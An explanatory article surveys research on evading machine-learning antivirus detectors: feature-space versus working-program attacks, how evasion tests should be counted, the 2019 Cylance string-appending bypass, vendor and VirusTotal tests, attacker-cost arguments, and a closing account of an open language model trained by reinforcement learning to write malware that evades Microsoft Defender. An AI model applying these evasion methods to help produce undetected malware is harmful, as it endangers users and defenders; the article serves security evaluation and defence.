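# Evasion of deployed machine-learning antivirus models, and whether the models can be repaired

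## Antivirus models in use and how malware evades them

Antivirus software inspects the files on a computer and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Early products looked for signatures, which are distinctive fragments or fingerprints that analysts took from known malicious programs and shipped to customers. A signature catches only malware that somebody has already analysed, and a small change to the file is often enough to defeat it. Malware authors automated these changes, and *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, a 2021 paper by the antivirus vendor Kaspersky, reports a resulting flow of hundreds of thousands of malicious samples a day. Vendors responded with machine learning, fitting statistical models to large collections of labelled files and then applying them to files that nobody has examined.

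An attacker can alter a malicious program so that an antivirus model classifies it as harmless even though it still does its damage. Such a program is usually called adversarial malware. Evasion means getting a malicious file past a trained detector without changing the detector.

### From file to verdict

Most models work only from features, which are measurements that software extracts from a file, such as its size, how random its bytes look, which operating-system functions it requests, and whether it carries a digital signature. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of data on 3.2 million files, reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. A common model for such data is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, which consists of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and their outputs add up to a single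 score. Other detectors, called raw-byte models, are neural networks that read the file's bytes directly, usually only up to a maximum length, and learn their own features during training rather than using hand-designed ones.

The detector flags a program as malicious when its score reaches a threshold. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) writes this rule as f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, where φ(P) is the features of program P, f is the model that scores them, and τ is the threshold. Raising τ makes the detector flag fewer harmless files but miss more malicious ones. The detection rate (the share of malicious files flagged) therefore means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless files flagged). The boosted-tree model that Joyce and colleagues trained detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

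Research papers conventionally use a false-positive rate of 1%, which is far too high for a product. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Kaspersky warns that even one false alarm in a million harmless files can have serious consequences, since a product that acts automatically on its detections might delete part of the operating system. Vendors therefore have to set the detection threshold high to protect their customers' legitimate software. This helps attackers, because a malicious program can still look suspicious and evade detection as long as it scores below the threshold.

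### Why products work in layers

Everything described so far concerns static analysis, which classifies a file by its contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and classifies it by what it does there. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents until it runs, hides much of the file from static analysis. To evade dynamic analysis, some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and avoids malicious actions if it is.

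Products combine the two, though vendors keep the details secret. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) draws on vendors' public documents to describe a typical order of signatures, then a static model, then dynamic analysis. The researchers built a working version with an emulator (software that imitates Windows) as the dynamic layer. This order saves time because each step is slower than the one before. Signature matching takes hundredths of a second, extracting static features takes about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

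A fast static check saves time only if it can clear files without further analysis. With a single threshold, the static model can block a file but can't clear it, so every harmless program goes on to the emulator. In the system that Ponte and colleagues built, the average wait with this design exceeded four seconds a file. They therefore also tried two thresholds. The static model clears files that score below the lower one, blocks files above the upper one, and passes the rest to the emulator. This is much faster but somewhat less resistant to evasion, because a malicious file that scores low enough never reaches the emulator.

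Commercial products also run lighter checks before heavier ones, with some variations. Microsoft lists light models on the customer's machine that give a verdict within milliseconds, larger models in the cloud that examine a file's full contents within seconds, and a sandbox for suspicious files. Kaspersky's 2021 paper describes a first pass with "lightweight" features that settles many files before the product computes any features that need more processing. Kaspersky's *Multi-layered approach to security* gives a different order, with emulation second and machine-learning models on the customer's machine fourth. Static and dynamic analysis can also overlap. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that the model that caught an outbreak of the Emotet malware in February 2018 was a boosted-tree ensemble on the customer's machine, and that its features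 came from the sequence of instructions the file produced under emulation.

### Spare room in a Windows program

Most of the research concerns Windows programs, whose file format has an unusually large amount of space that doesn't affect what the program does. A file opens with headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, followed by a table of the sections that hold its content, such as compiled code, text and images. The format still includes a header for DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Sections have to start at regular intervals, so the compiler leaves unused space between them. Windows ignores anything after the last section, and a program may also contain whole sections that its code never uses.

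The problem comes from detectors that measure the whole file, not from a flaw in Windows. In these detectors, content that the processor will never execute counts towards the score.

### Why learned features are fragile

A model learns whatever separates malware from harmless files in its training data, whether or not it has anything to do with malice. In a hypothetical example from Kaspersky, every training file above 10 MB happens to be malware, so the model learns that large files are malicious and flags large harmless ones. Kaspersky's concern is false alarms, but an attacker could also exploit this shortcut just by making a malicious file smaller.

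Malware classifiers can learn subtle shortcuts, which are features that help sort the training files but have no connection with malicious behaviour. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) trained classifiers on six mixtures of 8,792 files. Half of each mixture was packed malware and half was harmless software, and the share of harmless programs that were packed rose in steps from none to all. The researchers approximated each trained model with a small, readable decision tree, then checked the files to see what its most important features represented. When no harmless file was packed, the leading feature in most runs was a trace that a common compiler leaves in ordinary unpacked programs. When the mixture included packed harmless files, the models relied instead on fragments of digital-signature certificates, even when every file was packed. Between 85 and 90% of the top features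 had no connection with malicious behaviour. That percentage is uncertain because none of the mixtures contained unpacked malware and a small tree only roughly approximates a large model. The evidence that the models replaced one shortcut with another is stronger.

Raw-byte models have the same problem with different parts of the file. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) found that MalConv, a raw-byte network much used in research, based its decisions mostly on the file header and almost ignored the code and data. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by dividing responsibility for a score among the input bytes. Code accounted for about half of the total, more than the 2019 results suggested. But on harmless files, the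 unused space between sections accounted for 26% in MalConv and 41% in a second network. The sample had only 420 files, and all the harmless ones came from a single Windows system folder, so another collection could give quite different percentages, though even a much lower share would be a problem because these bytes do nothing.

An attacker can exploit what a model has learned by removing traces that it associates with malware or adding traces that it associates with legitimate software. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors on the same files, then attacked them with steadily larger perturbation budgets, meaning the amount of change allowed to the attacker, measured in bytes. On unaltered files, a boosted-tree model with hand-designed features and MalConv both scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure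 that combines detections and false alarms. The tree model scored 0.80 for robustness and MalConv scored 0.18, where 1 would mean that the detector still caught every altered file at every budget.

Another raw-byte network reached 0.79 in the same benchmark, so the results don't establish that hand-designed features solve the problem. The researchers suspect this network scored well because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and much of the added content fell beyond that point. A robustness score always depends on the attacks used to measure it.

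Malware also evades antivirus products outside the laboratory. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when the files first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with many products at once. At least a month later, five or more unrelated products recognised each of them. The boosted-tree model of Joyce and colleagues also did poorly on these files. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 at telling them from harmless files, compared with 0.90 for malware from families absent from its training data, so novelty alone does not explain the difficulty. The data don't show whether the people who wrote these files were trying to evade a learned model or only signatures.

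### Feature space and problem space

Research on evasion began with images. The attacker changes the pixels very slightly, in the direction that most reduces the model's score for the correct answer. For a neural network, the attacker can find this direction with calculus, by computing the gradient of the score. The numbers the model receives are more or less the image itself, so altered numbers that fool the model also give an altered picture that fools it.

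With malware, a change to the features a model sees may not correspond to any change that can be made to a real file. The feature space is the set of numbers or tokens that the model sees in place of the file, and the problem space is the set of real files and programs, which must still work after any change. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the first full account of the gap between them. A program's features are easy to compute, but it is generally impossible to work back from features to a program, because many programs can share one list of features and many lists match no program. Following a gradient might lead to a smaller file with more bytes of every kind, which cannot exist. Raw bytes are no easier to work with, since an arbitrary change to a single byte of code can stop the program from running.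 Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, therefore do not count an evasive list of features as an immediate threat, because somebody still has to produce a working program that has those features.

Working on the program itself has its own difficulty, because a real change rarely moves one feature alone. Adding a section in order to alter the text statistics also alters the file's size, its byte counts and its number of sections, and some of those movements may raise the score. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features. They also set out what a realistic attack has to specify:

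- which changes the attacker is able to make;
- what behaviour must survive them, which one can only test, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike;
- whether the result would look plausible to a human analyst;
- whether it would survive ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

These conditions make evasion take more work but don't prevent it. In the same 2019 study, the researchers produced thousands of working Android apps that evaded both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

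Malware authors can make larger changes than people attacking image classifiers. An altered picture has to stay close to the original or people will notice. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, as Gimenez and colleagues point out, so the file can double in size and be just as useful to its author. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast for models that read sandbox reports. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, they say that preserving the program's function is a hard limit, while the amount of change is only a soft one. A defence that guarantees correct verdicts under small changes, the standard guarantee for images, therefore assumes a restriction that malware authors do not have.

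Gimenez and colleagues define robustness relative to M, the set of changes available to the attacker. A detector is robust against M if, for every program P and every program P′ that those changcan produce from P, f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ. A single reachable P′ below the threshold is an evasion, however large the file has become. Robustness therefore depends on what M contains. Off-the-shelf tools can add content to a finished program, but removing an operating-system function that it imports generally requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. An attacker who cannot delete suspicious text can still dilute it with other content, which lowers any feature that measures its proportion. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that an attacker can shift almost any static feature at least partly.

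### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and learns about the model only from its outputs. The attacker may query the model repeatedly, altering the file after each result. Many laboratory attacks use the model's score at each step, but a product need not reveal the score, and a verdict alone gives much less guidance. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the file on a substitute model without querying the target, and relies on the target misclassifying it in the same way. This is plausible when both models have learned the same shortcuts from similar data.

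Partial, or grey-box, knowledge lies between these and may be the most realistic case for antivirus products. Vendors install signatures and light models on customers' machines, where a determined person can extract them, but keep the heavier models in the cloud. Ponte and colleagues therefore consider attackers who know nothing about the system's internals, only the signatures, only the static model, or both. Layers also make querying slow. Several hundred tries at about eight seconds each take about an hour for one file, so the researchers attacked the early layers and transferred the results to the whole system. They state that this understates what a patient attacker could do.

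White-box access helps an attacker less against boosted trees than the term suggests, because trees supply no gradient to follow. When Ponte and colleagues gave their attacker the static model itself, the attacker still had to search by trial and error, but could test attacks on an exact copy, privately and without limit. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge is still useful to a defender because it approximates the worst case, and a model that survives it does not depend on secrecy. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training data, the features and the model. Their attacker cannot tamper with the training data, which would be poisoning, an attack on what the next model learns.

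## Testing antivirus products and what the tests found

To test evasion, a tester alters a set of malicious files and counts how many the detector then misses. The count depends heavily on the test conditions, so the tester has to fix these beforehand and publish them with the result. They include what the attacker knows about the detector and the limits on the attack (the perturbation budget), such as the number of bytes added, separate changes made or queries sent to the detector. The tester should also state the detector's false positive rate, because a lower detection threshold catches more altered files but also causes more false alarms.

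### What to count

Suppose a detector flags 960 of 1,000 malicious files. A tester alters those 960, and 720 of them then pass as harmless. The attack success rate is 720 ÷ 960, or 75%. The detector still catches 240 of the 1,000 files, so its remaining detection rate is 24%, down from 96%. The 40 files it missed from the start are included in the total for the detection rate but not for the attack success rate, because they needed no attack.

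Counting those 40 as successes would change the rate only from 75% to 76%. The error is large when the detector is weak. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) tested attacks on a boosted-tree model from 2018 that detected only 42% of the unaltered files in one of the paper's collections. The attack tools got 18,441 of the 18,750 detected files past the model, a success rate of 98.4%. The model missed 92.5% of the whole altered collection, but it had already missed about 58% of the originals. It also caught 3,001 altered files that it had missed in their original form.

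The 98.4% is also a best-of-six result. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six configurations and, for each file, generally kept the version that the model scored lowest. An attacker with a private copy of the model could do the same, so the figure is a fair estimate of that threat, but it isn't comparable with the success rate of a single tool. Their threshold adds further doubt. It kept false positives below 0.1% on an earlier version of the model, but they warn that it may not do so on the version they attacked.

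Attack programs that learn from experience, like detectors, need to be tested on files that weren't used to develop them. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) trained an attack program that evaded a boosted-tree model with 90% of the files they had used to choose its settings, but with 54% of the 2,000 files reserved for the final test.

A test on a commercial product needs a control too, because the product also looks for malware signatures, and almost any change to a file can defeat some of those. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) included such a control when they tested Android malware in *DroidBreaker*. They replaced only the digital signature on 100 malicious apps, which changes each file's fingerprint but not its code. The average share of about 70 antivirus engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 22%. Their full attack lowered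 it to 13%. Roughly a third of the drop therefore came from a change that is little evidence of how the machine-learning models perform. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like a failure of the models.

### Whether the altered program still works

A low score counts as an evasion only if the altered file still does damage. Checking this is slow, so many researchers have only confirmed that the program installs and perhaps starts. Scano and colleagues compared that check with a stricter one. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone, exercised both in the same way for four minutes, and compared their error logs and their calls to the operating system. For one attack from 2020, all 100 altered apps installed. Of the 50 then run, 20 avoided crashing and only 8 behaved like the originals.

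The stricter check can change how attacks rank as well as their measured success rates. A 2023 attack had an 84% success rate against a well-known Android classifier, but only 28 of 50 altered apps still behaved as before, and Scano and colleagues put the corrected rate at 48%. The correction is rough because it applies the same average share of working apps to every detector. They were also comparing these attacks with their own, for which 46 of 50 apps passed, and they traced the four failures to the tools for unpacking and monitoring apps. Even the strict check can miss damage to a function that the program doesn't use within four minutes.

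Kozák and colleagues tested each kind of change to Windows programs separately before running any attacks. They applied the change to 100 harmless programs, ran the originals and the altered copies three times each in a sandbox, and compared their behavior. They chose harmless programs because malware may detect the sandbox and behave differently there. Adding a section left 98 of 100 programs intact with their own software, but only 4 of 100 with an older research tool. This method takes little effort because the researchers do this testing only once, but it doesn't establish that a file still works after dozens of changes in a row.

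Košťál and Jureček skipped this check, reasoning that their tools make only changes designed to preserve function. They found that one tool sometimes returned the same output for many different inputs, or returned the input unchanged. This happened almost 3,000 times across two collections, and they filtered those files out. Without this filtering, a test would have counted some of them as successes.

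If only 540 of the 720 evading files in the worked example still work as malware, the attack success rate falls from 75% to 56%. If the attacker uses the original versions of the other 180 files, the detector catches them, and its remaining detection rate is 42% instead of 24%.

Researchers disagree about how much more a realistic test should demand. Scano and colleagues would drop two of the conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set: that an altered app look plausible to an analyst, and that the alterations survive ordinary clean-up. They argue that no machine-learning detector for Android performs the clean-up, which is hard to do without mistakes, and that nobody has asked analysts whether the supposedly plausible apps look plausible. This seems right for measuring a product as it stands, because an attacker has no reason to defeat a step that the product doesn't take. A vendor who proposes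 clean-up as the repair would need to restore the clean-up condition.

### The Cylance case

The most thoroughly documented attack on a single product was the 2019 attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for businesses. Cylance, which BlackBerry bought that year for $1.4 billion, sold it as a replacement for signature updates. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance retrained its machine-learning model only about every six months, and the model took precedence over the product's signatures and hand-written rules.

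Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, studied a copy of Cylance's antivirus product and worked out how it scored files. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the project took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). The model ran on the customer's machine, and the product's log showed each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Although Cylance had encrypted the model and obscured the code, the researchers gained something close to white-box access.

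Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!*, published on 18 July 2019, describes how Cylance's antivirus product turned each program into about 7,000 features and scored them with a neural network. Many features depended on which pieces of text the file contained. This caught the researchers' attention because adding text to a program is easy, whereas most of its other properties are hard to change without breaking it. A second mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the network's score. One of these exceptions was a popular online game.

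Skylight's researchers thought it would be too difficult to make malware resemble the game closely enough to qualify for the exception, since the comparison used thousands of features. But they suspected that Cylance had created the exception after false alarms and had later retrained the network to recognise such programs as harmless. If so, the network might give too much weight to text typical of the game. They added text from the game to malicious files without changing the malicious code, and the scores rose sharply. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to +999.

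This is the weakness described earlier, in which content that the processor never executes counts towards the score. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, more or less accepted this explanation, telling Vice that in learning the attributes of good files, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

The change worked on all ten malicious programs that Skylight took from a list of the most common malware of May 2019. For a wider set of 384 malicious files, Vice reported a success rate of about 84%, and Skylight reported 88.5% with a heavier version of the change. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, issued a public notice titled *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It gives the success rate as about 85% according to the researchers and 50% according to Cylance's internal testing.

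Nobody has published enough detail to explain the difference. The two sides may have used different files, or Cylance may have counted detections by other parts of the product. Skylight's 384 files seem a sound basis for its figure. Their average score before the change was −0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the product must have been detecting nearly all of them. The disagreement hardly matters to a customer because even at a success rate of 50%, as the CERT Coordination Center observed, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that gets through, and would not have to rewrite the malware.

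#### "Universal"

Skylight called its discovery a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July that it was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a way past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Skylight used "universal" to mean that one fixed addition worked on almost any malicious file, whereas its researchers' earlier bypasses of antivirus products had needed new work for each program. BlackBerry took the word to mean a bypass of the whole product, which also had defences for memory and scripts.

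Skylight's claim, as Skylight meant it, holds up reasonably well, although the product still caught about a tenth of the files. BlackBerry's objection would be stronger if those other defences had stopped the altered malware. Skylight ran altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing blocked them. But Skylight doesn't say how many files it ran this way, so the test doesn't show that the other defences never helped.

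A related claim that the approach would work on other vendors' products was not tested. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the approach's effectiveness depends on how much weight a product gives its model. Ashkenazy therefore expected products from Symantec and Trend Micro to be safe, but suspected that two products that rely more on their models were not.

#### The repair and how well it held

Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, because Ashkenazy and Zini did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. BlackBerry did treat it as one, and announced a repair three days later. It had three parts:

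- controls in the parser, the component that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score;
- a change to the model so that it would notice when certain features became "proportionally overweight";
- removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry applied the repair to its cloud scoring first and promised new software for customers' machines within days.

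The speed of the repair bears on an argument that began before its release. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. Ashkenazy thought a quick fix could only be a blocklist, which attackers would easily defeat, and that a real fix meant making the model rely much less on text, then retraining and revalidating it. Ashkenazy also pointed out that removing the bias might bring back false alarms on games, which Cylance had presumably introduced it to stop. BlackBerry described changes to the model and its features, which go beyond a blocklist. But its description gives no false positive rate from before or after the repair, which leaves Ashkenazy's concern about false alarms unanswered.

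The evidence on whether the repair worked is not fully consistent. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reported on a test that the company had requested from SE Labs, an independent testing firm. SE Labs altered several types of common malware, using Skylight's technique and some others, and the updated product detected every variation. The announcement doesn't give the number of files or describe the other techniques. A day later, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. The company had told Skylight's researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had been unable to check.

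The CERT Coordination Center had already assessed the repair on 1 August. It expected the patch to stop attacks using the particular text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks take more work. But it thought the features left in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The Center inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files allow the same freedom. Later research on Windows malware has largely supported the inference.

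According to one sponsored test, the repair stopped the known attack and some related attacks in the business edition. None of these accounts describes anyone reverse-engineering the repaired model, as Skylight did with the original, to look for a new bias. That would have been a harder and more informative test.

### Kaspersky's attack on a model like its own

Skylight looked for one weakness from the outside, but a vendor can measure weaknesses more systematically, as Kaspersky did in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021). Its researchers built a simple neural network "similar to our product model" and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold for one false positive in 100,000 harmless files, which is far more realistic than the 1% false-positive rate common in research. This strict threshold reduced the detection rate to only about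 60%.

Kaspersky considered white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. Its grey-box attacker faces a model in the cloud, but can study the software that computes the features on the customer's machine and can scan any file to get a verdict. In the black-box case, the vendor also computes the features on its own servers. Kaspersky thought that this setup was the hardest to attack, but that vendors could rarely use it, because privacy law and network traffic limit how many whole files they can collect from customers. It tested only the white-box and grey-box attacks.

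With white-box access, the attack removed detection for about 89% of the malicious files that the network had caught. It followed the gradient of the score and made only changes that new sections could produce, leaving existing sections intact. Changing only the text features removed 80% of detections, and changing only the statistics of added sections removed 73%. The network was therefore vulnerable in at least two separate ways, and a repair focused on text, like Cylance's, would have left it vulnerable to changes in section statistics.

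These percentages probably make the attacks look somewhat more effective than they are. The researchers mostly changed the feature values directly. For text, they did not find a real string that would produce each change, or account for anything else that string would have altered. They say this made almost no difference in practice.

Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would work on every file but didn't find one. An average of the successful sections removed 17% of detections, and a few averages, each for a different group, removed 25 to 30%. An attacker would have had to tailor the changes to each malicious program. Skylight's success with a single addition therefore seems to reflect a particular bias in Cylance's model, whereas the underlying susceptibility is more general.

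Keeping the model in the cloud gave little protection. For the grey-box test, the researchers trained substitute networks of various designs on files that were not in the original network's training data, using labels from either the product or the original network. They then developed attacks against the substitutes and used them on the original. These attacks worked about as well as those made with white-box access, and occasionally better, but they needed more steps. They probably succeeded largely because the substitutes used the same features as the original.

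Most of the defences Kaspersky tried did not help. Training a second network on the scores of the first failed, and so did adding random sections and text features during training. A third method scored each file many times while randomly switching off parts of the network, since altered files tended to get less consistent scores. It detected half of the altered malware but also flagged about 10% of unaltered malware as altered. Kaspersky doesn't say how often it flagged harmless files, which would determine whether a product could use the method.

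Kaspersky instead recommends monotone models, in which added content can never lower the score, and several layers of detection. It concludes that confusing one model "will not, by itself" make its products misjudge malware. That is plausible, since its complete product detected a good deal that the network missed, but the article reports no attack on that product.

### Leading engines

Kozák and colleagues tested eight commercial products, chosen from a March 2023 comparison by the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. They used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries changes to files and learns from the results which ones to apply. The agent trained against a public boosted-tree model and received only the model's verdicts. The researchers then submitted the altered files to the commercial engines without further adjustment. For comparison, they ran a version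 of their own program that chose changes at random, and MAB-Malware, an established research tool that also trains against the tree model. The figures are the share of originally detected files that evaded each target.

| Attack | Boosted-tree model | MalConv | Average of eight engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| MAB-Malware | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| Random changes | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

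The last column is weaker evidence that good products resist adversarial malware than it may appear, because these were transfer attacks. The agent had learned to fool one tree model, and even MalConv, another isolated research model, stopped most of its files. Kozák and colleagues report a more telling result for MAB-Malware, which evaded commercial products up to 48.3% of the time when its developers attacked them directly in earlier tests. The products, files and years differ, but those differences alone probably don't explain the gap between 48% and 2.6%. Košťál and Jureček cite even higher figures for MalwareTotal, whose developers reported evasion rates of 93% and 99% against two unnamed commercial products.

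Part of the gap reflects real strength in the products. A commercial engine combines its models with signatures and rules, and a file that fools the model may still match one of those. Kozák and colleagues took their malware from a public repository, so the vendors had probably analysed much of it already. The isolated model is also easy to evade by current standards. In 2026 tests by Košťál and Jureček, the tree model from 2018 detected 42% of one malware collection before the files were modified. Its successor, the EMBER2024 model of Joyce and colleagues, detected 97.6%, and the attack tools that Košťál and Jureček tried against it had relatively little success.

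The results for random changes are harder to explain. Random changes did worst against both research models but best against all eight engines, with evasion rates from 2.15% to 34.48%. One weak engine raises their average, but without it the average would still be 8.4%, more than three times the trained agent's figure. Kozák and colleagues don't test an explanation. Perhaps the trained agent had learned to use only the few changes that work on the tree model, while random choice produced a wider variety, some of which disrupted other engines' signatures. Košťál and Jureček describe a similar pattern in a tool from 2018. On one set of files, its trained version cut the median number of engines detecting a file from 54 of 65 to 26, while random changes cut it to 16. Testing only the most sophisticated attack can therefore underestimate the risk to a product.

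All of these engine figures are also uncertain because Kozák and colleagues tested the engines through VirusTotal instead of installing the products. VirusTotal warns that its versions of the engines may differ from those on sale and that each vendor decides the settings, according to a statement quoted in *Maat* (2020), a study of VirusTotal scan results. In that study, BitDefender's engine on VirusTotal missed every app in a sample of Android apps, whereas the version that customers could install from Google's app store detected 70% of them. Engines on VirusTotal may also run without the vendor's cloud analysis. A test there can therefore make a product look weaker than it is, so a miss should be treated as a reason to test the installed product with all its layers switched on.

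### Product tests of 2026

Two tests from 2026 also used VirusTotal. Košťál and Jureček submitted a subset of their altered Windows files to its 70 engines and looked separately at ten products that the testing institute AV-TEST had rated highly. The files had beaten the 2018 model more than 90% of the time, but most of the highly rated products resisted them well. A few of the ten were noticeably less resilient, and some engines in the full set of 70 were highly vulnerable to nearly all of the attack tools.

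The tools trained against the 2018 model generally did worse against commercial engines than those trained against other targets, which again suggests that poor transfer is part of the explanation. The researchers didn't check whether the modified files still worked, so some of the recorded evasions may involve broken programs. Like Kozák and colleagues, they withheld the vendors' names, which avoids revealing weak products to criminals but leaves customers unable to tell whether they own one.

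Antivirus products did worse in the Android test by Scano and colleagues. The number of VirusTotal engines that flagged each app guided the attack directly, without a substitute model. After at most ten queries per app, the average detection rate had fallen from 27% to 13%. The number of engines, out of 70, that detected an app fell from 22 to 15 in the most resistant malware family and from 19 to 6 in the least resistant. Mobile engines from two major vendors missed most of the altered apps.

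The drop from 27% to 13% means that about half of the detections disappeared after a handful of queries, with changes that had usually preserved the app's behaviour in the researchers' other experiments. The 13% is not the remaining detection rate of a typical mobile product, because nearly three-quarters of the engines, on average, had not flagged the original apps, and many of those engines may not be designed for Android at all.

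VirusTotal shows each engine's verdict but not how the engine reached it. When an altered file gets through, the tester can't tell whether it evaded a learned model, a signature or both, and so can't tell whether a better model would have caught it. Answering that requires access to the model itself. Researchers have had that access in a few cases, including a commercial model that reads sandbox reports and the file-type model in Gmail.

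## What attackers do against detectors in use

Security researchers and vendors carried out all the deliberate attacks in the previous section, including the one on Cylance. A vendor deciding how much to spend on a repair also needs to know whether criminals do anything similar. Published lists of "real-world" attacks don't settle this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, most of them from a catalogue that the research organisation MITRE maintains. In some, academics attacked real products without malice, and it isn't clear who would have a malicious reason to do the same.

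### The argument from cost

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that criminals have little use for these attacks. The six researchers, from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, argue that an attacker with enough resources will always succeed, so a defence works by increasing the effort an attack takes, and a sensible attacker uses the easiest method that still works. Following the gradient of a model's score is seldom the easiest, because it requires the model or a good substitute, and the model is only one part of the system. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks on automation, on the account and on its activity before a model judges the content, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible.

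Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security firm gave researchers the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to compare pages with known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other pages they reviewed were unlike the training data. The 100 pages used blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or left out the company's name. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

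This sample can't settle the matter, because it contains only pages to which the detector gave an uncertain score. A page that evaded the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts, and a good gradient attack would aim for that. Another limit, which Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, is that a finished page rarely shows whether its maker computed gradients or guessed. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

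An attacker's effort is also hard to measure. Researchers usually count queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using the example of a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A lone entrant who used 608 queries had finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with automated tools and little human effort. A criminal who can query freely would presumably rather make more queries than take weeks longer.

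Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the antivirus vendor Sophos, made a similar argument about malware in a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. Berlin thought that finding an evasive change took little effort, and that the hard part was building a tool that produces varied malware with no common trace for a vendor to recognise. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and the criminals would have to rewrite their tool. Earlier in the exchange, the researcher Battista Biggio had suggested that an automated search over combinations of changes could still help find blind spots in a complex product. Biggio answered Berlin that the published attacks were meant to expose insecure model designs, not to get past a whole antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two had different attackers in mind, since Berlin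 was talking about mass campaigns and many research papers assume a subtle attacker with few targets.

The evidence on gradients has not changed much since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any concrete case. But attackers can do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best version and repeat. The earlier tests on commercial engines support this, since random changes evaded them more often than a trained attack program did. The resources needed for each trial and for the engineering that Berlin described therefore matter more than gradients. AI models that write code could reduce both.

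### AI-assisted evasion

Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* describes a 2025 experiment in which Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained an open language model, Qwen 2.5, to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The work took about three months and cost $1,500 to $1,600. The training rewarded the model first for programs that worked and then for those that raised fewer alerts. About 8% of the trained model's attempts evaded Defender. Among general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude succeeded less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 1.1%.

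An 8% success rate can be useful to an attacker with a private copy of the product, who can discard the failures before they reach a victim. At that rate, roughly one attempt in 12 or 13 would pass. The experiment therefore demonstrates real evasion, though by a researcher on a test machine. It doesn't show how long such a program would stay undetected once Microsoft had seen it, and the published figure doesn't separate Defender's learned models from its other layers. The results for the general-purpose models date from mid-2025 and are probably out of date.

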